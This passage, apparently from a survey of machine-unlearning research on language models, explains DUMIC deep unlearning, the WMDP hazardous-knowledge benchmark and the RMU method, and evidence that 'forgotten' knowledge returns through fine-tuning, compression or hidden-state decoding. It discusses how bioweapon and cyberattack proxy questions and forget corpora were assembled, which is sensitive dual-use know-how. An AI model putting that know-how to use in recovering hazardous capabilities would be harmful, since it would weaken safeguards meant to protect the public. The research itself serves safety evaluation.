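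Wei and colleagues also tell the judge not to use outside knowledge. This keeps it from recalling the answer, which would make every well-known fact look inferable. But a person trying to recover the target can use outside knowledge, so a judge that follows this instruction might miss what Susan's jury service reveals to anyone who knows the local geography.

### Finding the paths inside a model

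Both projects measure the problem but don't identify what a developer should remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does, called Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC). Its example is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, characters in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. A model that has forgotten this may still retain the fact that Arthur is their father.

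They call such a chain of facts a supporting path, and take its confidence to be that of its least certain fact. If u(t) is the unlearned model's confidence in fact t, the confidence of path P is

C(P) = min of u(t) over all facts t in P

The model has deeply unlearned target e if, for a chosen threshold γ, u(e) ≤ γ and C(P) ≤ γ for every supporting path P. Superficial unlearning requires only the condition on u(e). Deep unlearning adds degrees of confidence to the closure definition, but it limits each path separately. With a threshold of 0.3, a model could keep five paths at 0.3 each. If each had an independent 30% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 83%.

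DUMIC first searches for paths from Ron to Ginny. It queries the model for facts related to Ron and collects the people and things in the answer. It adds others that are missing from the answer but that it can detect with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into words. It then asks the model how each one is related to Ron. Every confirmed relation extends a path by one link, and the search continues from there until it reaches Ginny or a limit on length. At the last permitted step, it checks only for a direct link to Ginny, which saves many queries. The whole search took an average of 80 seconds per target on one model and 158 on another.

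The next stage discards paths that connect the two names without supporting the target, such as a path showing only that Ron and Ginny attended the same school when the target is that they are siblings. A language model judges whether the facts on each path jointly support the target, using only those facts. DUMIC then tests the original model on each fact with a multiple-choice question that includes "Unknown" as an option, and keeps the fact only if the model answers correctly and confidently.

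The remaining facts form a graph. DUMIC weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, then looks for the set with the lowest total weight whose removal would leave no path from Ron to Ginny. It adds these facts to the target to make the forget set, which any ordinary unlearning method can then use.

### Why a cut is easy to compute

Susan's case fits this scheme. One link runs directly from Susan to Philadelphia (d), two run from Susan to Elm Court (b and c), and one runs from Elm Court to Philadelphia (a). Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in a, 0.8 in b, 0.6 in c and 0.7 in d. The confidences for a and d add up to 1.6, and those for b, c and d add up to 2.1, so the minimum cut is {a, d}. Adding t0 to this cut gives the smaller of the two minimal deletion sets.

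Finding the smallest deletion set is NP-hard in general, but computers can quickly find a minimum cut between two points, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates them, even in large graphs. Each link can be treated as a pipe whose capacity is its weight. The most water that can flow from Susan to Philadelphia is 0.7 through d and 0.9 through a, or 1.6 in total, which is also the weight of the minimum cut. The two are always equal, as was proved in the 1950s. An algorithm can therefore add flow until no more fits and find the cut among the full pipes, without listing all the paths, which may be extremely numerous.

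This works because when two paths in a graph meet at a point, the first part of one joined to the second part of the other is also a path. Witnesses in general don't have this property.

DUMIC may remove more than necessary. Joining halves of approved paths can create a route that the judge never approved and that doesn't support the target, and DUMIC's cut must break that route too. If the cut had to break only the approved paths, the problem would again be to hit every set in an arbitrary collection, and DUMIC would no longer be fast.

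Some deductions also aren't paths. A shared father proves only that Ron and Ginny are at least half-siblings. Proving that they are full siblings takes four facts: Arthur is the father of each, and Molly is the mother of each. In the graph, these facts form two paths, one through each parent. Removing any one of these facts breaks the deduction, but a cut must break both paths, so it removes two. If the judge considers the paths one at a time and rejects each as insufficient, all four facts stay and the deduction still works. Paths can express "this or that" through parallel routes and "this and then that" along one route. They can't express a conclusion that needs several separate lines of support at once, which a Datalog rule can easily express.

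DUMIC computes a cut for each target separately, which also keeps the problem easy. Finding the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that separates three or more pairs of points at once is NP-hard. Confidence is a doubtful measure of a fact's value. In Susan's case, the cut with the lowest total confidence removes the location of Elm Court, and with it the cities of 199 other tenants, but the total doesn't include that loss.

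### Results on Qwen and Gemma

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. They used other language models to extract a reference graph of 4,122 facts about 1,862 people and things from the seven Harry Potter books. For each model, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths as targets.

A forget set with only the targets contains 100 facts. Adding every fact on the supporting paths that the search found raises this to 616 for Qwen and 639 for Gemma. Using the minimum cut instead gives 236 and 232, or about 1.3 extra facts per target.

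The main measure, the Unlearning Effectiveness Score (UES), gives a supporting path a score of 1 if the unlearned model gets any of the path's facts wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise the path's score is the proportion by which its confidence has fallen. The researchers average these scores over each target's paths and then over the targets. The table shows two of their five unlearning methods. "Nearby facts" is the share of related questions, excluding the supporting facts, to which the model still gives its original answer. "Reasoning" is the score on a standard set of reasoning tasks, which was 0.90 for Qwen and 0.81 for Gemma before unlearning.

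| Model and method | Facts to remove | UES | Nearby facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| | Targets and all support | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, NPO with a retain set | Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| | Targets and all support | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
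| Gemma, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| | Targets and all support | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, NPO with a retain set | Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| | Targets and all support | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

When the researchers used gradient ascent to remove all the support, Gemma gave none of its original answers about nearby facts and solved none of the reasoning tasks after a single pass through the forget set. NPO without a retain set had the same effect. Both versions still scored about 0.73 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the researchers only compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. The model probably still had much of its knowledge but could no longer write a usable reply. Its perfect UES means very little, since this measure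 treats every path as broken when a model answers every question wrongly.

The minimum cut avoided the collapse and beat removing the targets alone with all five methods on both models. But its UES was only 0.49 to 0.70 on Gemma, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 on Qwen. An incomplete search may partly explain this. The search found 1,376 valid paths on Gemma, about half the number in the reference graph, and 2,618 on Qwen, about four-fifths. Without the Jacobian lens, it would have found 828 on Gemma and 2,218 on Qwen.

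Some of the improvement came from training on more examples, so choosing supporting facts helps less than the headline comparison suggests. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's targets-only set to 236 examples, the UES for NPO without a retain set rose from 0.79 to 0.89. Choosing supporting facts instead raised it to 0.93. Across the five methods, the advantage of supporting facts at equal size was between 0.03 and 0.17, but they also changed more of the nearby facts in every case.

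UES has the same weakness as recall. Qwen's 100 targets have about 32 reference paths each, so a score of 0.93 could mean that every target still has two paths fully intact, when one is enough to deduce it. The score also leaves out the target itself. A count of the targets with no surviving path, similar to Success-DU, would have been more informative.

UES falls considerably as the number of targets grows. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen, it was 0.99 for the 50 targets with the most supporting paths, 0.92 for the top 100 and 0.73 for the top 200. With SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, it fell from nearly 1 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search covers the additional targets less well. These targets also have fewer paths each, so one missed path lowers their scores more. A developer with thousands of facts to remove has little reason to expect the score achieved with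 50.

Results were even worse with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When only the targets were removed, three of the five methods had a negative UES on Qwen, meaning the model had become more confident about supporting facts than it was before. Using the minimum cut improved all five scores, but only gradient ascent exceeded 0.55, and the model's reasoning score fell to 0.62 with that method.

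### Questions that take several steps

Other benchmarks include questions that require the model to combine facts. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses facts from Wikidata, a public database of general knowledge, and ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense associations such as what a tool is used for. If the target fact is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, the tests include a direct question, paraphrases, a question that reverses the fact, and "multi-hop" questions that reach it through up to three links, such as which physicist who developed relativity won the prize. The unlearning methods train only on direct questions.

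To measure damage fairly, Dahal and colleagues keep a set of facts about the same subject that shouldn't help anyone recover the target. When the target is an award, they may keep the winner's birthplace but not the place of the ceremony. They confirm by searching the graph that no chain of up to three links leads from a kept fact to the target.

They also propose Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping (NEDS). It uses NPO to train the model away from the target while training it to keep answering questions about ten closely related facts. The table gives results on Wikidata facts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Higher scores mean more forgetting in the first four columns and better-preserved facts in the last. In-context unlearning works through the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

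| | Direct | Paraphrased | Reversed | Multi-hop | Kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| In-context unlearning | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

A direct question is a poor test of forgetting. After unlearning with NPO, the model recovered many more of the answers when the question was reversed or took more steps to answer than when it was asked directly. NEDS did much better, and left the model knowing nearly as many of the other facts as it had at the start.

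Its perfect multi-hop score doesn't establish deep unlearning, however. The questions test whether this model will produce an answer that passes through the target, whereas the closure definition requires that nobody can derive the target by combining the remaining facts. NEDS may even work against deep unlearning, because it deliberately strengthens the target's closest neighbours, which in Susan's case would include her tenancy and the location of Elm Court. The facts used for scoring are checked for chains that lead back to the target, but NEDS has no such check for the ten facts it reinforces.

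### From family trees to laboratories

These experiments targeted invented families, characters in novels, general facts from public databases and common-sense associations, not hazardous knowledge. Such targets are a good place to start because everyone agrees on what makes two people siblings, and the full list of facts that prove it is safe to publish. If the target were a dangerous laboratory method, DUMIC's intermediate output would list ways to reconstruct the method from information in the model, and the developer would have to guard that list as carefully as the method itself.

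The results so far also suggest that unlearning would work less well in harder cases, such as removing knowledge of a dangerous technique. In the EDU-RELAT tests, unlearning did the most damage to closely related facts, and the facts most closely related to a dangerous technique are the legitimate science around it.

Researchers could not simply rerun these experiments on WMDP, a test that safety researchers already use, because it is a collection of separate questions with no record of which answers imply which others.

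## Hazardous knowledge defined by test questions

Provenance and deep unlearning both start from the facts that lead to a target. Researchers can instead ask the model about the target and treat the knowledge as removed if the model can't answer.

### The case for testing ability

People worry about hazardous knowledge in a model because of what the model could help someone do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as quoted in xAI's (2025) safety framework, covers models that give "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card similarly considers whether the model could "meaningfully help" someone, and neither document lists facts that a model must not know.

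When test questions define the knowledge to be forgotten, it doesn't matter how the model reaches an answer. A model asked where Susan lives might use the stored sentence, her voter registration, or her tenancy at Elm Court together with its location, or it might guess from her local telephone number. A direct question tests all of these routes at once, including derivations that tracing provenance misses because nobody wrote a rule for them.

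Testers can estimate how much a model knows about a field by asking it a sample of questions, as teachers do with exams. They don't need a complete list of dangerous facts, which would be nearly impossible to compile and reckless to publish.

Public questions also let researchers compare methods. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) complained that developers' tests for dangerous capabilities were private and covered only a few routes to harm. They published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions that test knowledge close to hazardous information rather than the hazardous information itself.

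### Building the WMDP questions

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. General knowledge, such as what mitochondria do, should stay in the model. They would not publish the most dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for smallpox. WMDP's questions come from the middle level, which includes expert virology and methods for reconstructing viruses.

The test questions cover precursors, components and neighbours of the hazard. Research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new ones. A cyberweapon's components include a payload and a way to spread. Questions about neighbours are in the same area as the most sensitive material but fall just short of it, as some questions about chemical synthesis do.

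Precursors and components fit the provenance account because removing one breaks every derivation that needs it, though other derivations may survive. Neighbours don't fit because removing either the neighbour or the hazardous knowledge may leave the other intact, even if a model that knows the neighbour is likely to know the hazardous knowledge too.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to complete.

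| Field | Stages in the threat model | Questions | Forget corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Choose a threat, design it, build it, test it, release it | 1,273 | Research papers used to write the questions |
| Cybersecurity | Gather information, find a weakness and prepare an attack, break in, keep control | 1,987 | Passages from the code-sharing site GitHub |
| Chemistry | Obtain materials, synthesise, purify, transport, deploy | 408 | None |

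At least two experts from different organisations checked each of the 3,668 questions, and the set cost more than $200,000. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitivity, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls. The biologists also left out additional information about releasing pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

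Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. An unlearning method succeeds if it brings accuracy close to 25% while the model keeps its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation.

The method works from a forget corpus, a body of text that serves as the forget set, without access to the test questions. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass", had a language model rate each passage for usable offensive detail, and kept those that scored at least 9 out of 10. The method has to generalise from these texts to the rest of the subject, much as Triantafillou and colleagues' definition of unlearning requires.

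Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. They also report that unlearning carried over to a private dataset of more hazardous biology, as it should if the test questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge.

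### Scrambling the model's activations

Li and colleagues published WMDP with an unlearning method, RMU, which Xue later tried on Wikipedia contributors. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word), and the next layer uses them as input. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes RMU's aim as scrambling these activations on hazardous text and leaving them unchanged on other text.

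RMU follows the usual recipe, L = L_f + λL_r. At one chosen layer, let h_old(t) be the original model's activations for token t and h_new(t) those of the model in training. Then

L_f = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over the forget text

L_r = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the retain text

Here u is a random direction, fixed before training, and c controls how far training pushes activations along it. Minimising L_f drives the activations for every hazardous passage towards the same large random vector, so they no longer give later layers information about the passage's subject. Minimising L_r keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. Training changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

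An earlier version of RMU pushed the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that a random direction worked just as well, as long as the activations became larger. RMU therefore doesn't give the model a beginner's understanding of virology. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* shows that the push lowers the model's confidence in each token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

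The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
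| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Because guessing earns 25%, the raw scores understate the change. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, correct for this with

(accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

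Correcting accuracy for guessing gives the share of answers a model knows, assuming it either knows an answer or guesses at random. RMU lowers this share for Zephyr from 52% to 8% in biology and from 25% to 4% in cybersecurity. The best of three earlier methods reduced Zephyr's raw biology accuracy only to 43.8%, and it lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 after RMU.

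### Benchmarks with and without a retrained reference

Unlike TOFU, WMDP doesn't compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget corpus. In TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. Because the authors are invented and the fine-tuning is short, training a reference model on only the remaining authors takes little compute.

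The unlearned model and the reference model are both scored on questions about removed authors. The score for each question is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer relative to wrong ones. A statistical test then compares the distributions of the two models' scores, and its p-value is called forget quality. This is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models behaved alike. A value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

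A model that merely refuses to answer fails this test. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, added an instruction to refuse any question about a removed author. Forget quality was 0.003 with 1% of the data removed and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ with 5% removed, because the model still gave the correct answers high probability. Their own method redirects activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. It scored 0.77 and 0.0014, so it passed on the smaller set with all the information still in the weights. The smaller set has only about 40 questions, which also makes a real difference harder to detect.

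Yoon and colleagues point out that some later papers use TOFU's questions without the reference model and count wrong answers as forgetting. They also describe two other benchmarks, MUSE and RWKU. MUSE uses a retrained model for one of its six criteria, privacy leakage, which it measures with membership inference attacks. For memorised text and knowledge, it scores how much the model's output overlaps with the original, and less overlap is better. RWKU has no retrained reference and tests real-world knowledge with fill-in-the-blank questions, ordinary questions, membership inference attacks and adversarial prompts.

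Each scoring rule implies a definition of what has to go.

| Benchmark | Retrained reference | What the model must lose |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Yes | The influence of the listed questions and answers |
| MUSE | For privacy leakage only | The influence of the listed text, and the ability to repeat it or answer questions about it |
| RWKU | No | The ability to answer questions about the target, however worded |
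| WMDP | No | The ability to answer the questions, with the corpus as a guide |

### Where the questions and the corpus disagree

WMDP describes hazardous knowledge in two ways, through its questions and through its forget corpora. The two differ most clearly in chemistry, which has questions but no corpus. Li and colleagues thought the chemistry questions were useful for measuring hazard, but doubted that unlearning chemistry would be worth the loss of general ability. A model unlearned with the published corpora therefore keeps nearly all the chemistry knowledge tested as a proxy for hazard.

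In biology, the corpus covers more than the questions. A question might concern one finding in a paper, but the paper also contains background and routine laboratory methods, and RMU scrambles the model's activations on all of it. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell to chance, although Li and colleagues wanted to keep introductory virology. They had collected a retain set of general biology papers that might have protected it. But RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, so they used Wikipedia articles instead, and neither set trained the model to keep ordinary virology.

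The cybersecurity questions test skills that the corpus doesn't isolate. About 880 of the 1,987 questions require interpreting low-level code, program functions or network traffic. A programmer can learn this from ordinary textbooks on computer architecture and operating systems. Li and colleagues included both topics in their searches when collecting their unused retain set. A model could lose everything specific to the offensive passages and still answer many of these questions.

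The two descriptions also imply different target scores. Under the retraining standard, the target is the score a model trained without the corpus would get. That would probably be well above 25%, because other documents report the same findings and general biology is enough to rule out some options. To score 25%, the model would have to do worse than a good student who has never read the papers.

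When the test questions and the corpus imply different targets for forgetting, the questions take precedence because they determine the score. A method that exactly removed the influence of every paper in the corpus would still fail if the model could answer the questions. Because a method could also pass by blocking the answers without removing anything, a low score alone does not show that the knowledge is gone.

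The scoring rule works with any subject. Li and colleagues also applied it to three tasks they built from MMLU, one of which requires the model to forget international and professional law but keep jurisprudence. RMU reduced Zephyr's score on the two subjects to be forgotten from 56.7% to 27.8%, but its jurisprudence score also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. None of these subjects is inherently hazardous, and only MMLU's category names separate what the model must forget from what it must keep.

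Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, use another of these tasks, economics, for their main WMDP result. They find material to remove by looking for confident statements that trusted sources don't support. They acknowledge that this can't identify accurate information that should be removed, which requires "a policy or provenance signal". Hazardous knowledge is dangerous because it is accurate, so someone still has to choose the target. Their method reduced economics accuracy to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score below chance by failing to give valid answers, or by avoiding the correct ones, which would require it to have kept some information about which answers are correct. The target should therefore be 25%, and lower scores shouldn't count as better forgetting.

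### Scores and system cards in 2026

Leading models now answer most WMDP questions correctly. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4 scored 82.2% in biology, 55.3% in cybersecurity and 64.7% in chemistry. xAI's 2026 *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 90.0%, 90.1% and 85.3% in the same subjects, measured without the safeguards used in the public version. The biology score was slightly lower than the previous model's 90.9%, while the score on a harder virology test rose from 65.5% to 67.4%. With scores this high, WMDP's biology questions are no longer a good way to compare the best models.

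A high score on the test questions doesn't stop a release. xAI describes Grok 4.6 as below its safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. For biology and chemistry, its December 2025 framework required a deployed model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of an internal set of restricted queries. xAI enforces this partly with filters that monitor conversations, which suppress answers without removing the knowledge from the model.

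WMDP is one of several tests in that framework. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory problems, often with images. BioLP-bench tests whether the model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes VCT as shared among the major laboratories through an industry body. The cyber tests listed in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card* are hacking challenges, including Cybench. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card includes a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack.

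This shift follows from the argument for testing ability. If the worry is what a model can help someone do, then asking it to find the fault in a failed experiment gives better evidence than asking it multiple-choice questions. But these tests are even less useful than WMDP for deciding what to remove, because a developer who learns that a model is too good at troubleshooting virus cultures still has no forget set.

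*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. They relied on blocking harmful outputs and preventing theft of the weights, and most weren't trying to remove the knowledge.

WMDP is still easy to run and widely used in unlearning research. Inspect Evals, a test library hosted by the UK government, includes a version that scores models by accuracy. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's corpora as the forget set, scores models on its questions, and reports somewhat better results than RMU. It tests Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, which are both far smaller and older than the models in developers' system cards.

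RMU's early success hasn't carried over reliably to other models of that size. Atil and colleagues tried it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their score multiplies the share of WMDP questions that a model gets wrong by the share of MMLU questions that it gets right, both corrected for guessing. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral, but only from 0.27 to 0.28 on Olmo, and made no difference on Llama or Qwen. Their own variant did better on Mistral, Qwen and Olmo but scored 0.00 on Llama, which means Llama's MMLU accuracy had fallen to about chance. Some of RMU's weakness may come from its settings, since Li and colleagues had to tune λ separately for each model, from 350 for Yi to 1,600 for Mixtral.

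## Whether a low test score shows that the knowledge is gone

RMU lowered several models' WMDP scores nearly to the level of guessing. This is the first point where the rival definitions lead to different conclusions about the same model. The result counts as a success if the goal is to remove the ability to answer those questions, but if the goal is to remove the training influence or the facts themselves, it shows only that the model does badly on one test.

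A model can score low on a test of the target knowledge and still hold that knowledge. The developer may have chosen the wrong target, for example by listing one fact and leaving others that imply it. The unlearning method may be too weak to remove the target, or the test may be too poor to detect what remains. A better definition of the target would help only in the first case.

### Recovery after unrelated training

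After unlearning, models often regain the targeted knowledge when they are fine-tuned on unrelated material, which researchers call benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions in MMLU, then fine-tuned it on other subjects such as chemistry. The model could then answer the business questions again. Chemistry questions don't teach business, so much of the business knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

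The same happened on the WMDP benchmark. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make Zephyr-7B unlearn biology or cybersecurity, then fine-tuned it on up to 600 maths problems or news articles. The model recovered some of the knowledge it had supposedly unlearned.

Researchers at first attributed this to shared topics. In one case, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel recovered parts of it after training on descriptions of the characters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that syntax matters more than topic. The unlearned model's representations of texts with similar syntax are close to its representation of the forgotten text, so training on them changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten text would. This might also explain the business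 answers, since all MMLU questions share one format.

A recovery test needs a control, because further training may teach the answers or make them easier to guess. Let M_u be the unlearned model, M_r a model retrained without the forget set, F(M) model M after a fixed amount of further training, and s the score on the forgotten questions. The recovery that counts against the method is

s(F(M_u)) − s(F(M_r))

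Suppose further training raises the unlearned model's score from 25% to 55%. If the retrained model reaches 27% after the same training, the difference is 28 points, and the unlearned model had probably kept much of the knowledge. If the retrained model reaches 52%, the difference is only 3 points.

A control model retrained without the target facts doesn't always keep scoring low on them. In earlier work on image models, most unlearned models recovered what they had forgotten, but a retrained model did not. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies knowledge-graph embeddings, small models that represent each person or thing as a list of numbers and use the lists to score possible links between them. There, the retrained model recovered as well. A likely reason is that the remaining facts help to predict the missing one, in which case the problem is the choice of target.

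Some tests use part of the forget set for the further training. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did this with the news articles in MUSE, for 75 training steps, in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning*. The table gives overlap scores, where higher means that the model reproduces more of the articles or of the correct answers about them. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. PARS, the paper's own method, trains a model so that a separate decoder can't read the answers from its internal activations.

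| | Articles, after unlearning | Articles, after further training | Answers, after unlearning | Answers, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

Before unlearning, the scores were 56.3 for articles and 63.7 for answers. SimNPO ended well above the original model on the articles, so it must have learned some of the text during the further training. Without a retrained control, it is impossible to tell how much of the other increases came from new learning and how much from knowledge the model had kept. PARS did best, with article overlap 35% lower than SAM's, though the figure in the paper's text is 61%. On TOFU, PARS and NPO tied.

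The experiments with unrelated material are better evidence, and they mostly suggest that the unlearning methods are weak. They also show that the measurement is poor, because researchers usually score a model only immediately after unlearning.

### Changes too small to survive compression

Developers often compress a model before release by rounding its weights. With 4-bit weights, software rounds each trained weight to the nearest of only 16 values available within its block. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.0100 and 0.0108. A weight of 0.0101 rounds to 0.0100. If unlearning moves that weight to 0.010102, it still rounds to 0.0100, so compression erases the change. An update this small changes the compressed weight only if the original weight was already very close to the midpoint between two values.

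*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that unlearning typically changed a model's weights by 47 to 828 times less than the gap between neighbouring values in the compressed model. It cites a 2025 paper by Zhiwei Zhang and others, which found that compression could restore up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. Its own results are more mixed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, and on MMLU after unlearning but before compression.

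| Model and subject | Method | Original | Unlearned | Compressed | MMLU (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | Gradient ascent | 76.3 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 (60.3) |
| | NPO | 76.3 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 (60.3) |
| | SimNPO | 76.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 (60.3) |
| | MANSU | 76.3 | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 (60.3) |
| Qwen-3-8B, cybersecurity | SimNPO with projection | 53.7 | 33.3 | 44.3 | 71.5 (74.1) |
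| | MANSU | 53.7 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 72.1 (74.1) |

Gradient ascent regained five points in biology, but its MMLU score shows that it had already ruined the model, and 31% is not far above guessing. NPO and SimNPO regained nothing on that test. Qwen showed the clearest recovery, with a version of SimNPO that steers its updates away from directions that matter for retained text. The model kept nearly all its general ability, and compression restored more than half of its lost cybersecurity accuracy.

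Sadhu and colleagues' remedy, MANSU, finds the layers that contribute most to the answers to be forgotten, changes only those layers, and enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. Compressing the models treated this way lowered their WMDP scores further in every case they report. But the compressed Llama model still answered 39% of the biology questions correctly, and Qwen had forgotten little about cybersecurity before compression.

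If compressing a model restores an answer it was supposed to forget, the unlearning method was weak, because it barely changed the weights. The test was also flawed if the testers scored only the uncompressed model but users would get the compressed one.

### Answers that remain in the hidden states

A model's last layer turns its final activations, or hidden states, into a score for every possible next token. Changing a model can stop it from giving an answer while its hidden states still contain that answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the output carries no information about the answer. Suppose the hidden state moves along some direction depending on the answer, and this movement makes the last layer add the same number to every token's score. The probabilities then stay the same, just as two tokens have probabilities of 73% and 27% whether their scores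 are 2 and 1 or 7 and 6. The output therefore doesn't show the movement, which can still be read from the hidden state.

In the theorem, S is the answer, C is the text so far, Z is the next token and R is the hidden state. I measures how much seeing one variable, such as R, reduces uncertainty about another, such as S.

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

Here μ_S is the average position along the direction for each answer, N(μ_S) measures how widely those positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise. The quantity ε measures how far the last layer's response is from adding the same amount to every score. If ε is zero, no information reaches the output through this direction, however much the hidden state contains.

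To test whether knowledge actually survives unlearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer on hidden states from 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the rest. One question asked when the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. They also turned WMDP's biology questions into open-ended questions. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods compared, 31.2% against 42.5% for NPO, yet the decoders recovered more from its hidden states.

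Li and colleagues had also tested RMU's hidden states and found little, but their linear probes only had to pick one of the four options and may have been too simple to detect what remained. A successful probe can also mislead, because it may have learned something during its own training. TOFU's 400 forget questions concern only 20 authors, so unless the researchers put all the questions about each author in either the training set or the test set, the decoder could learn about an author in training and use this to answer the test questions. The researchers don't describe running the same decoders on a retrained model, which would have shown whether this happened.

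Jang did include a retrained model in the tests on image classifiers. The test copies features for the forgotten class from the original model into the unlearned one and checks whether it recognises the class again. The retrained model started from a network pre-trained on a large image collection, and its later training excluded the class "bird". It recognised none of the birds before the features were copied and 96–99.6% of them afterwards. Jang concludes that features from pre-training had survived. If so, the retrained model was the wrong reference for removing all knowledge of birds, because birds were excluded only from the later training. But the copied features may also have supplied some of the information that the test was meant to find.

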